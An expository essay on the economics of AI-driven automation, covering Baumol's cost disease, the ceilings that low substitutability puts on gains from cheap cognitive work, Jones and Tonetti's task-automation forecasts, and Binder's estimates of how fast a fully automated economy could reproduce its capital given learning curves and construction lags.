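Growth slows if people still want both goods and services but only goods become easier to produce. Suppose people always buy one unit of services with each unit of goods, and each of 100 workers can produce one unit of either. Split evenly, the workers produce 50 pairs. If factories become ten times as productive, about 9 workers can make the goods while 91 provide the services, and output rises 82 percent to 91 pairs. The next tenfold improvement adds only 9 percent, because nearly everyone already works in services. After that, the economy grows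 about as fast as productivity in services, the slow sector.

Nordhaus tested the argument in *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), using American industry data from 1948 to 2001. Industries with slow productivity growth had rising relative prices, and their real output grew more slowly than other industries' did. Their share of the economy still increased, which lowered overall productivity growth. The drag was gradual, and American incomes kept growing.

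### The most that free cognitive work can add

Baumol's argument is strongest when people buy goods and services in fixed proportions, which means an elasticity of substitution of zero. To allow for some substitution, economists use the constant-elasticity production function

Y^ρ = a · C^ρ + b · P^ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is total output, C is cognitive work, P is everything else, and a and b are constants. The exponent ρ is negative when σ is below one. In competitive markets, the cost share of cognitive work, s, equals a · (C/Y)^ρ.

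Now let AI multiply the effective amount of cognitive work by m while everything else stays the same. The ratio of new output to old is

(s · m^ρ + 1 − s)^(1/ρ)

Because ρ is negative, m^ρ shrinks toward zero as m grows. Output therefore can't rise by more than a factor of

(1 − s)^(1/ρ) = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 this is 1/(1 − s). If cognitive work has a cost share of 30 percent, output can make a one-time gain of at most 43 percent. The first 13-fold improvement, which is one year's progress at Epoch AI's rate, raises output 38 percent. The second adds another 3 percent, and all later ones together add about a quarter of a percent. The table shows the results for other elasticities.

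| σ | Output gain from one 13-fold improvement | Output gain if cognitive work becomes free |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 43% |
| 0.75 | 76% | 192% |
| 1 | 116% | No limit |

The elasticity σ affects the gain far more than the pace of AI progress does. When σ is 0.3 or lower, the first improvement brings almost the whole gain, so even much cheaper AI adds very little after that.

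In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Jones and Tonetti apply the same formula to the American economy. Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP, so unlimited free software would add about 2 percent to GDP at σ = 0.5 and less than 1 percent at σ = 0.3. If a third of GDP pays for cognitive labor, making all of it free would add less than 20 percent at σ = 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a later calculation by Jones, in which cognitive labor makes up half of all inputs and replacing it raises GDP by 19 percent, which matches the formula's result at σ = 0.2.

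The formula leaves out two ways cheap cognitive work could raise the ceiling. Office workers who lose their jobs may move into physical work, and AI research may improve physical technology. Either would increase P. If P rose by 20 percent, the ceiling in the example with σ = 0.5 would go from 43 to 71 percent.

### From a ceiling to a growth rate

The ceiling applies to a fixed set of tasks, but machines keep taking over new ones. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage of automation that began at least 200 years ago with inventions such as the spinning jenny. In their model, production requires many tasks that can't easily replace one another, and machines take over a growing share of them.

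Each newly automated task lets people concentrate on the tasks that remain. Suppose machines take over 2 percent of the remaining tasks every year. The same workforce then has about 2 percent more labor for each task it still does, and fewer tasks depend on scarce labor. If the capital share (the part of national income that goes to owners of machines and buildings) stays constant, output per worker grows at the rate

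x/(1 − σ)

where x is the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year. With x at 2 percent and σ at 0.5, this is 4 percent a year.

In this model, steady automation produces steady growth, so growth need not speed up even over a century of new machines. The model can also explain a roughly constant capital share. As machines become more plentiful, the tasks they already do become cheaper, which lowers the capital share, but automating new tasks raises it, and the two effects can offset each other. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), however, automating new tasks has the larger effect when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so the capital share rises.

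Aghion and his coauthors also found that growth can become explosive if machines take over every task in both production and research. But if some tasks still require people, slow improvement in those tasks eventually limits growth.

### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti try to measure this process. Their model allows machines and people to improve at different rates, and a firm automates a task when a machine becomes the cheaper option. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The benefit comes later, because the machine keeps improving faster than the person would have. This gives

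productivity growth = baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the part of output growth that doesn't come from more capital and labor. The baseline includes both people getting better at their tasks and other changes, such as better product quality.

To use this equation, Jones and Tonetti need to know when firms automated each task. They used OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By these estimates, the automated share of tasks in American private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

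They also assume that the tasks firms automate next use at least as much labor as the average remaining task. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with things people find easy, such as walking, but do well at things people find hard, such as chess. The table gives their March 2026 results, and the figures in the last two columns are minimums.

| Sector | Remaining tasks automated per year | How much faster machines improved than people, per year | Productivity growth lost if automation had stopped |
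|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, from 1950 | 1.7% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture, from 1950 | 2.0% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Motor vehicles, from 1987 | 2.4% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| Retail, from 1987 | 1.6% | 8.5 points | 50% |
| Software, from 1987 | 3.2% | 3.8 points | 50% |
| Computers, from 1987 | 4.2% | 9.5 points | 20% |

The last column gives the productivity growth that private business would have had if machines had kept improving at their actual pace but had taken over no new tasks after the starting year. Growth would have been much lower than the actual 1.2 percent a year. Machines would have become extremely good at the tasks they already did in 1950, while people continued to do everything else by hand.

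These results depend heavily on the estimates from Deep Research. If firms automated tasks at half the estimated rate, the minimum for private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic". The assumed elasticity matters less, but lowering σ from their 0.3 to 0.1 would reduce the 87 percent to 57 percent.

### Two simulated futures

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks and raise output. They simulate one future in which machines keep improving at the rate they have across private business, and another in which all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

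If past patterns continue, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.3 percent in 2040 and 3 percent in 2080, according to Jones's May 2026 slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. People in 2060 would be 15 percent richer than if growth had stayed at 2 percent.

Jones calls the faster future "Moore's Law Everywhere". Growth starts at 4.7 percent and reaches 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040, when people are about three times as rich as on the 2 percent path. By 2050 they are more than 23 times as rich. In the March version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people remain essential to some tasks. At that point the model no longer describes the economy, because it has no separate limits on energy or raw materials.

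Despite its name, this future has machines improving more slowly than computer chips. In the March calibration, they get about 10 percent better at their tasks each year. Solar modules got cheaper at a similar rate, though price is a different measure of progress. But the scenario requires every machine, including cranes and smelters, to improve this fast. The median technology in Farmer and Lafond's data got only about 6 percent cheaper a year.

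The simulations are less informative about the distant future. Jones and Tonetti consider one case in which machines eventually do every task, another in which people always have to do 3 percent of tasks, and one in between. If past patterns continue, income is almost the same in all three cases for 75 years. After that, growth explodes in the first case, while in the second it falls toward 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

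In the intermediate case, long-run growth is

Φ · n/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ measures the strength of the feedback loop. With n at 1 percent and Φ at 0.95, income eventually grows 19 percent a year. If Φ is 0.90, it grows 9 percent, and if Φ is above one, growth explodes. The historical data can't determine Φ that precisely.

The forecasts for the next few decades have been more stable. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti estimated that income in 2060 would be 19 percent above the old trend. The estimate was 13 percent in March and 15 percent in Jones's May slides. Jones and Tonetti released another version in November, so small differences between these estimates mean little.

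In *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of his journal article, Jones (2026) says growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. He also stresses that nobody knows what automating intelligence will do. He became a paid employee of Anthropic on June 30, 2026, after finishing the article.

### Do scarce inputs stay hard to replace?

All these forecasts assume that σ stays well below one. Jones and Tonetti base their value of 0.3 on studies of how easily capital replaces labor. They cite a review by Gechert and colleagues, which found an average of 0.3, and estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 by Young and 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval. They treat these estimates as upper limits on σ between tasks, because a firm can also replace labor by automating a new task.

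Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014), by contrast, compared long-run trends across countries and estimated an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of about 1.25. The economy may therefore become more flexible over decades than short-run studies suggest. The σ between tasks could still be low, because automation may account for much of the long-run substitution.

Computers provide a more direct test. They became vastly cheaper and more powerful, so if they could easily replace other inputs, their share of income should have kept rising. In American private business, that share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. It fell even though firms use far more computing than before, as one would expect if σ is below one. The data come from a 2024 government release, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI data centers.

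Nordhaus's results over half a century also fit a low elasticity, because slow industries took a larger share of the economy as their prices rose. But part of that shift may have happened because people want more health care and education as they get richer, whatever the price.

The Industrial Revolution shows that an economy can stop being held back by a scarce input. Before it, Britain depended on land for food, fuel and horse feed. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) find that, until about 1600, British wages rose only when the population fell. After 1750, population, wages and the capital stock all grew quickly. If land had remained as important, rents should have soared, but they stayed almost flat.

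Coal is the most likely reason. A steam engine could do the work of horses without needing fields for feed, and coal could replace firewood without needing a forest. Coal changed the input that supplied heat and motion, but people still needed both, so σ between tasks could have been low throughout.

Robots that do physical work would be the closest modern parallel, with labor in the role of land. Cheap cognitive work alone would be more like better farm management, which helps but leaves the economy dependent on land. Labor has more varied uses than land had, so it may be harder to replace. The change in Britain took several generations, and British output grew only about 2 percent a year in the nineteenth century, fast by earlier standards but far below what economists now call explosive growth.

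Past data may not help much in predicting the effects of a 13-fold annual fall in the price of cognitive work, because the studies rely on much smaller price changes. If cognitive labor has a one-third share, as Jones and Tonetti assume, a σ of 0.5 instead of 0.3 would raise the ceiling on the output gain from less than 20 percent to 50 percent. That would be a large but one-time increase.

### Physical tasks that people may have to keep doing

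*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) argues formally that people will remain necessary for some physical work. It builds on a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which computers can do any human job with enough computing power, and labor's share of income falls toward zero as computing power grows. Bara adds the assumption that physical tasks need much more computing power than cognitive ones.

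People then remain necessary if some essential physical task would take infinite computing power, or if the world's computing power stops growing before there is enough of it. The conclusion follows almost directly from these assumptions, and Bara offers little evidence for either. If physical tasks need only finite computing power and the supply keeps growing, machines eventually do everything in this model too.

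Bara's numerical example shows how uncertain the timing is. In the example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work, and the world's computing power grows about 22 percent a year. Machines take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after 92. But the example uses 10^22 operations as the world's total for a year, while Bara also gives that figure as an estimate of the world's capacity in FLOPS, which normally means operations per second. With this corrected, machines would take over physical work after about six years. The example also has only half a million workers, and using three billion along with the correction would raise the six years to about 50.

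The model also leaves out the cost of robot hardware, such as motors, hands and batteries. For many physical jobs, that cost may matter more than computing power.

### How fast machines take over the remaining tasks

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that Jones and Tonetti's model contains little that is specific to AI. In the model, research improves machines in general, whereas real companies have a strong incentive to work on bottlenecks. If electricians become scarce and expensive, more firms will try to build a robot electrician. The model also doesn't let AI research accelerate itself independently of other kinds of progress.

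Coey also points out that AI can help workers without replacing them. An electrician might use it to diagnose a fault and then repair the wiring by hand. Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out this kind of improvement to a weak link because it has either a machine or a person do each task. Coey suggests adding digital workers to the model as well, since their number could grow much faster than the human workforce.

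These are reasonable objections, but Coey hasn't built a model that shows how much they matter. Another reason for caution is that construction productivity has declined for a long time, even though a solution would have been very valuable. Digital workers could help plan a building, but they would need robots to put it up.

The blogger at Bayesian Investor accepts much of the model but expects automation far sooner, and predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's faster scenario. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

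The blogger mainly argues that σ matters only while people have to do the tasks that hold back production. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably do for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. The blogger also argues that AI became general-purpose only about a decade ago, so Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, barely capture the change.

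In the growth formula, if the elasticity σ is 0.2 and the capital share stays constant, 30 percent growth requires machines to take over about 24 percent of the remaining tasks each year, compared with 1.7 percent historically. Raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 at the historical rate of automation would increase growth only from about 2.1 to 3.4 percent. So the blogger is right that, within this model, the pace of automation can matter more than the elasticity.

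The evidence for such a fast pace is much stronger for cognitive tasks than for physical ones. The blogger cites benchmarks on which AI has rapidly caught up with people, including the evaluation group METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and argues that the trend will carry over to physical work. Cost also matters, because firms in Jones and Tonetti's model automate a task only when a machine is cheaper. Anthropic estimates that robots can compete with people on cost for only 0.3 percent of job tasks.

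Even cheap and capable robots would not produce 30 percent growth on their own. In this model, a constant capital share means the effective amount of capital grows as fast as output. At 30 percent growth, the economy would have to double the productive capacity of its machines about every 2.6 years, by both improving them and building more.

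## How fast an automated economy could reproduce its own capital

In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth stays modest for decades because some of the work still requires people, who can't be manufactured as machines can. Full automation would remove that limit, and growth would then depend on how quickly factories, mines and power plants could produce more of themselves.

### Machines that make machines

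Suppose an economy has only machine shops and steel mills, and both use the same all-purpose robots. Each robot in a shop builds two new robots a year. Each new robot takes one load of steel, and a robot in a mill makes one load a year. To build 100 robots a year, the economy needs 50 robots in shops and 100 in mills. It therefore produces two-thirds as many robots each year as it already has. If one robot in 15 wears out each year, their number grows at the rate

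2/3 − 1/15 = 0.6 a year

This is a continuous rate, which means new robots start work immediately. Their number grows 82 percent in a year and doubles in just under 14 months. The continuous rate is the economy's self-reproduction rate, the fastest steady rate at which its capital can grow if it reinvests everything. Economists also call it the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it.

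Most of the robots work in mills, so speeding up the mills raises the growth rate more than speeding up the shops. Doubling the speed of the mills raises it to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the shops. If half the robots worked in shops instead of a third, there would be too little steel, and the growth rate would be only 0.43.

A real economy has thousands of such links between industries. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s to record them. The tables list what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity that goes into aluminum and the aluminum that goes into aircraft. With data on each industry's buildings and equipment, they give the equation

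x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x is the list of every industry's yearly output. The matrix A gives the inputs used up per dollar of output, D the replacements for worn-out capital, and B the capital needed to produce a dollar of output a year. An industry growing at rate g has to expand its capital at that rate, so new capital takes up gBx. The self-reproduction rate is the highest g at which the equation balances with positive outputs. For the robots, the equation reduces to 1 = 1.5 × (g + 1/15), which again gives 0.6.

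### An estimate from American industry

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, applies this method to 398 American industries. Binder uses 2017 input-output tables and assumes that machines can do every job but production methods otherwise stay the same.

One analysis first assumes that machine labor is free. If plants kept their present hours, the economy could then grow at a rate of 0.61 a year. Running plants day and night, with ordinary downtime for maintenance, would raise the rate to 0.85. It would be 1.38 if plants never stopped, but some downtime is unavoidable.

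Robots and computers cost money, so Binder adds them as two more industries. He assumes that a mass-produced humanoid robot costs $30,000. If it works around the clock, replacing workers who cost $30 an hour, it produces about $260,000 of value a year and pays for itself in six weeks. For computing, he uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10^15 operations per second would plausibly match a human brain. By that estimate, a server with eight AI chips, which costs about $425,000 including its share of the data center, could replace more than 100 workers.

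The table shows how the rate falls as he adds these and other costs. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | Present hours | Day and night | No downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free machine labor | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and energy need twice as much capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| New capital takes time to start work | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
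| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The delays average one month for equipment and six months for buildings. With these delays included, plants that run day and night could double the economy in about 1.2 years.

The last row uses the Ramsey model, a standard economic account of how people weigh consumption now against consumption later. It gives a growth rate of

(g − ρ)/η

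where g is the self-reproduction rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Binder's results fit a ρ of about 10 percent and an η of about 1.5. The economy then reinvests a little over half its net output, grows at 0.32 a year and doubles in about 2.2 years.

Saving therefore matters at least as much as any physical adjustment in the table. If people reinvested a fifth of net output, an economy with a self-reproduction rate of 0.59 would grow about 12 percent a year. To grow 30 percent a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, it would have to reinvest about 44 percent. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), an essay about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the work people do). Most of the rest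 replaces worn-out capital.

But today's saving rate may be a poor guide, because it comes from an economy where extra factories are of little use without workers to staff them. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to keep up with rivals. For an economy that reinvests half its output, the essay gives a doubling time of 20 months. Applying the same share to the 0.59 rate gives 28 months.

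A tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing would also slow growth substantially. In Binder's detailed results, it cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 per year before mining costs and delays are included, so the economy takes 18 months to double instead of about 11. Binder nevertheless says that such an increase would not affect growth significantly. Even the tenfold case may be too optimistic, because Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing needed to match a brain spans a factor of 10,000.

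In Binder's calculation, construction would make up 20 percent of output in an economy growing at its maximum rate, up from 5 percent today, and machinery would make up 17 percent, up from 1 percent. Robot manufacturing and data centers together would make up only about 2 percent, because most of the work goes into the factories, power plants and equipment that surround them.

These rates also describe physical output, which Binder does not convert into GDP. Jones and Tonetti forecast income, so their figures are not directly comparable with his. If Baumol's cost disease pushed most spending into services that people still provide, the number of machines could double every year while measured GDP grew much more slowly.

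### Two simpler estimates

In their Forethought research note on robots, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar answer in two ways. One compares factories' annual output with the value of their physical capital. In 2022, American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that pace, factories need about two years to produce as much capital as they contain.

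That figure is too pessimistic in one respect, because it leaves out compounding. If each new factory immediately helped to build the next, the capital stock would double in about 1.4 years, before allowing for wear. Factories take time to build and robots cost money, but automated plants can run all night, and better management could make growth two to four times as fast. After adjusting for these factors, Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of about a year or less.

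Their other estimate is of how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months.

This leaves out most of the cost of expansion. The price of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, because the factory's owner can spread its cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the number of factories would have to double every year too, which would raise this part of the cost tenfold. Building the factories faster than usual would raise it further. After these corrections, Davidson and Hadshar get one to two years, which cheap AI labor in design and planning could reduce to about one.

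The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting the factory comparison, and all the estimates assume capable, inexpensive robots. Davidson and Hadshar expect the first doublings in the real world to take a few years. They note that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has at times doubled about every two years. But those industries could draw materials, workers and machinery from a much larger economy. An economy that doubled as a whole would have to expand its own suppliers at the same pace.

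### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow at its maximum rate. A simple model shows roughly how long the change could take. Suppose investors put a share f of today's output Y into a fully automated sector each year, and that sector reinvests everything it makes. Its capital K grows according to

K′ = gK + fY

where K′ is the increase per year. If the sector starts from nothing and needs v dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, its output matches that of the old economy after

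(1/g) · ln(1 + gv/f) years

Let g be 0.6 and v be 3, roughly the current US ratio. If investors put in 13 percent of output, about what the United States now spends on buildings, housing and equipment, total output doubles in 4.5 years. If they put in only 0.1 percent, doubling takes 12.5 years. Investment is 130 times smaller in the second case, but the wait is less than three times as long, because the automated sector soon supplies most of its own capital.

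Binder also modeled the change with 71 industries. In this version, a planner chooses how much each industry produces and invests, while people consume at least as much as they do now. Machinery and metals double within months, because they start small and a growing economy needs much more of them. Energy grows the slowest of the essential industries, because it is already large and power plants take a lot of capital, so Binder uses energy output as a rough measure of the whole economy's size.

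With no delays and all plants running day and night, energy output doubles in 2.4 years. At present operating hours, it doubles in 4.3 years. If plants run day and night but new capital takes half a year to start work and people save half their income, the first doubling also takes 4.3 years, and the second takes another 2.3 years. With a one-year delay and a saving rate of 30 percent, the first doubling takes almost seven years.

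Converting existing buildings and equipment to new uses saves a few months at most. Much of today's capital is housing, which people still need and which would be of little use as factory space.

These times are measured from the moment machines can do every job at a competitive cost. In the model, the economy also has experienced automated builders from the start. In practice, investors might hesitate, and the first automated factories might take longer to build. But firms may already have built many robots and data centers by then, which would give the expansion a head start.

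### Production methods for cheap labor

Today's factories use production methods chosen for a world where labor is expensive. Binder argues that an automated economy would grow considerably faster if those methods could change. His central estimate for that case, which assumes only methods used now or in the past, is a self-reproduction rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

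Some of the gain comes from removing things that only people need, such as a mining company's payroll department, office space and excavator cabs. Removing these costs gives a rate of 0.88. That rate already assumes that builders match the fastest construction times on record and that permits take no time, which would require governments to change their rules.

Better management and cheaper, less durable equipment raise the rate further. A machine that lasts 30 years is a good investment today, but in an economy that doubles every year, almost all of its output would come too late to matter much. A flimsier machine made with half as much steel could be the better choice. Firms could also return to using more labor and less machinery, since robots and computing would cost about 8 percent of present wages. Together, these changes raise the rate to about 1.3.

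American history provides some evidence that such methods could work. Binder calculated the self-reproduction rate of the American economy at earlier dates, assuming free labor, and found that it has more than halved since 1947. Firms replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed per unit of output. A 1947 steel mill, with many workers and little equipment, might therefore suit a robot economy better than a modern mill would.

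He then allowed a choice of methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for up to 97 goods. Using only goods that he could compare in physical units, such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours, and removing what only people need, he gets 1.12 a year. Using all 97 goods, and assuming better management and less durable equipment, he gets 1.7 to 1.8 a year.

The lower end of the range is much better supported. Comparisons over 70 years miss changes in quality, and the limits on how flimsy equipment can be are Claude's engineering estimates rather than measurements. The effect of cheap labor is an extrapolation, because economists measured how firms respond to small changes in wages, not to a fall of more than 90 percent. Binder also did not recalculate mining costs for the new methods, so the results are not directly comparable with his 0.59.

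### Growth when capital gets cheaper

So far the cost of capital has stayed constant. If it falls along an experience curve, each round of expansion makes the next one cheaper, and growth accelerates.

Let K be the capital stock, and suppose that every kind of capital follows Wright's law with the same exponent b. In an economy that doubles every year or so, most of the capital ever built is recent and still in use, so cumulative production is roughly proportional to K. The cost of new capital then falls in proportion to K^(−b), and the same output buys K^b times as much of it. Without learning, the increase in capital per year would be aK, where a is a constant. With learning it is

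K′ = aK · K^b = aK^(1+b)

The growth rate, K′/K = aK^b, now rises as the economy expands. To find out how quickly, consider K^(−b), which shrinks as K grows:

d(K^(−b))/dt = −b · K^(−b−1) · K′ = −ab

So K^(−b) falls at a constant rate. It reaches zero, which means that K becomes infinite, after a time

K₀^(−b)/(ab) = 1/(b·g₀)

where K₀ is the initial capital stock and g₀ = aK₀^b is the initial growth rate. If b is 1/3, a learning rate of 21 percent, and g₀ is 0.6, this takes five years. The first doubling takes about a year and each later one takes 79 percent as long as the one before, so even an endless series of doublings would be over in five years.

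| Years | Capital without learning | Capital with learning | Doubling time at the growth rate then reached, with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 14 months |
| 2 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 8 months |
| 3 | 6 | 16 | 5.5 months |
| 4 | 11 | 125 | 3 months |
| 4.5 | 15 | 1,000 | 6 weeks |

Learning makes only a modest difference in the first two years. Almost all of its effect comes later, when the formula is least reliable.

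Capital cannot become infinite on a finite planet. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. If each unit of capital kept needing as much energy as it does now, capital on Earth could not exceed about 3,000 times today's level. With learning, the formula reaches that limit after 4.7 years, when capital would be doubling about once a month. Without learning, it takes 13 years.

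Other limits would probably slow growth well before then. Factories take time to build and bring into service. Solar panels also have to run for a while before they generate as much energy as it took to make them, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats this energy payback time as a limit on the growth of any economy that depends on them.

Some capital may also never get much cheaper. In Binder's model, buildings and other structures make up roughly half of the capital in a fast-growing economy, and American construction has been getting less productive for decades. If that half never got cheaper, learning could at most double the growth rate, from 0.6 to 1.2 a year. Even one essential component that doesn't get cheaper prevents the formula's runaway acceleration.

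The five-year figure also depends on a high learning rate. The table shows how long it takes until the formula reaches infinity at the 21 percent rate and at the two wartime estimates for a broad range of military products, both with and without counting outside progress as experience.

| Learning rate | Initial growth of 0.6 a year | Initial growth of 0.32 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 5 years | 9 years |
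| 7% | 16 years | 30 years |
| 4% | 28 years | 53 years |

At the lower learning rates, ordinary compounding would reach the limit on solar energy long before learning caused runaway growth. An economy growing at 0.6 a year without any learning would reach that limit in 13 years.

Davidson and Hadshar expect much shorter doubling times because they allow for far more growth. They estimate that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, a billion times as many as manufacturers have made so far. Their middle extrapolation then brings the doubling time down to a few hours. But unlike humanoid robots, factories, roads and power lines are already too numerous to grow a billionfold on Earth, so their costs would fall much less.

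Forethought's fastest case gives a doubling time of less than a second, which no physical process could achieve. Forethought instead suggests a limit of days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These animals eat food that other organisms have already made, while machines would have to start from ore and sunlight. One reader of Forethought's note objected that the energy needs of a solar-powered factory make the minimum doubling time longer.

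### From possible growth to likely growth

The self-reproduction rate is a maximum for a given set of production methods, and it assumes that every industry expands in the right proportion. No planner or market has coordinated growth this fast. In the robot example, sending half the robots to the shops instead of a third lowers growth by more than a quarter, and real investors would make many such mistakes at once. AI might plan better than people, but it would need accurate information from thousands of suppliers whose prices and capacities changed every month.

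Averages can also hide bottlenecks. Binder's tables treat all of an industry's output as interchangeable, so they do not show a shortage of one specialized machine if the industry as a whole has enough capacity. Advanced chips are a likely example, because making them requires a long chain of unusual equipment and materials. Computing is a small part of the capital in his model, but it can still delay the rest if nothing can replace it.

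The most important assumption is that capable robots will be available. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control machinery, since some of those jobs already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, which suggests that control was often a greater obstacle than hardware. This makes it plausible that robots could do most industrial work, but it is weaker evidence that they will soon be cheap and durable enough to replace people everywhere, since robots can still rarely compete with people on cost.

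Growth could continue for a while even if machines couldn't do a few tasks. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, moving all workers to those tasks would let production grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, this would take about five years. The calculation assumes that former accountants and drivers could learn the remaining work quickly, and that the remaining tasks take no more labor than average. But Moravec's paradox suggests that some of the most labor-intensive physical work could be among the last to be automated.

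Governments might also block such rapid expansion. Binder expects any ban to fail eventually, because a country that permitted automation would become far richer and stronger than its neighbors. But the expansion needs land, power lines and mines, which local opposition can delay even where the national government supports it.

Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thought Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but reveals "very little about its likelihood". Binder partly agrees. He accepts that economists who predict slow growth may be right if full automation never happens, but he calls this a claim about technology rather than economics. He is largely right about physical output. Even with a fifth of net output reinvested, his model gives growth of about 12 percent a year, so full automation and growth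 of 2 or 3 percent could coexist only if something else held back construction or investment.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* measures how much of each dollar spent on a good ultimately goes to owners of capital rather than to workers, across the whole supply chain. If machines could make more machines without human help, that share would approach 100 percent for robots, steel and factory equipment, so tracking it is one way to see whether the world is moving toward such an economy. Higher profits or lower wages could also raise the share, so the evidence would be stronger if employment in those supply chains fell while output grew.

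## Construction time and factory ramp-ups

A half-built factory produces nothing. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could grow at a rate of 0.59 a year, assuming average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Many real projects take much longer. Long enough delays limit growth more than the machines' productivity does.

### How a delay limits growth

The construction lag is the time between committing resources to new capital and its first useful output. Suppose each unit of capital produces a units of new capital a year, which start work after a lag of L years. The capital that starts work today is then whatever the economy produced L years ago:

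K′(t) = a · K(t − L)

If capital grows at a steady rate g, the economy had only e^(−gL) times as much capital L years ago as it has now. Dividing both sides by K(t) gives

g = a · e^(−gL)

Because g appears on both sides, it is easiest to find by trial and error. Let a be 0.8 a year, close to Binder's rate before delays. With a lag of half a year, g is 0.594, because 0.8 · e^(−0.594 × 0.5) is also 0.594. The table gives g for other lags, and for machines that are twice as productive.

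| Lag | Growth rate, a = 0.8 | Doubling time | Growth rate, a = 1.6 | Gain from better machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10 months | 1.60 | 100% |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.98 | 65% |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 17 months | 0.75 | 54% |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 22 months | 0.54 | 44% |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 35 months | 0.32 | 34% |

Better machines raise growth less when the construction lag is long, because the amount of new capital coming into use depends on the size of the economy when construction began. The faster the economy grows, the smaller it was then relative to today. With a five-year lag, even machines ten times as productive would raise the growth rate only from 0.24 to 0.54.

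For small changes, making machines 1 percent more productive raises the growth rate by 1/(1 + gL) percent, where g is the growth rate and L is the lag. Shortening the lag by 1 percent raises it by gL/(1 + gL) percent. If the lag equals the doubling time, gL is 0.69, and better machines raise the growth rate by 59 percent as much as they would with no lag. Once the lag is more than about 1.4 doubling times, shortening it by 1 percent raises growth more than making machines 1 percent more productive.

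A lag also prevents capital from becoming infinite in a finite time, as it did after five years in the earlier formula for falling capital costs. If new capital takes a year to start work, everything that starts work in the next year comes from capital that already exists, so the amount is finite. The same is true of every later year, although growth can still keep speeding up.

Binder's full model in *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives milder results because it has separate lags for buildings and equipment. A lag for buildings alone lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.68 if it lasts half a year, to 0.60 if it lasts one year, and to 0.49 if it lasts two. Buildings make up only about half of the capital, so the other half can still be used immediately.

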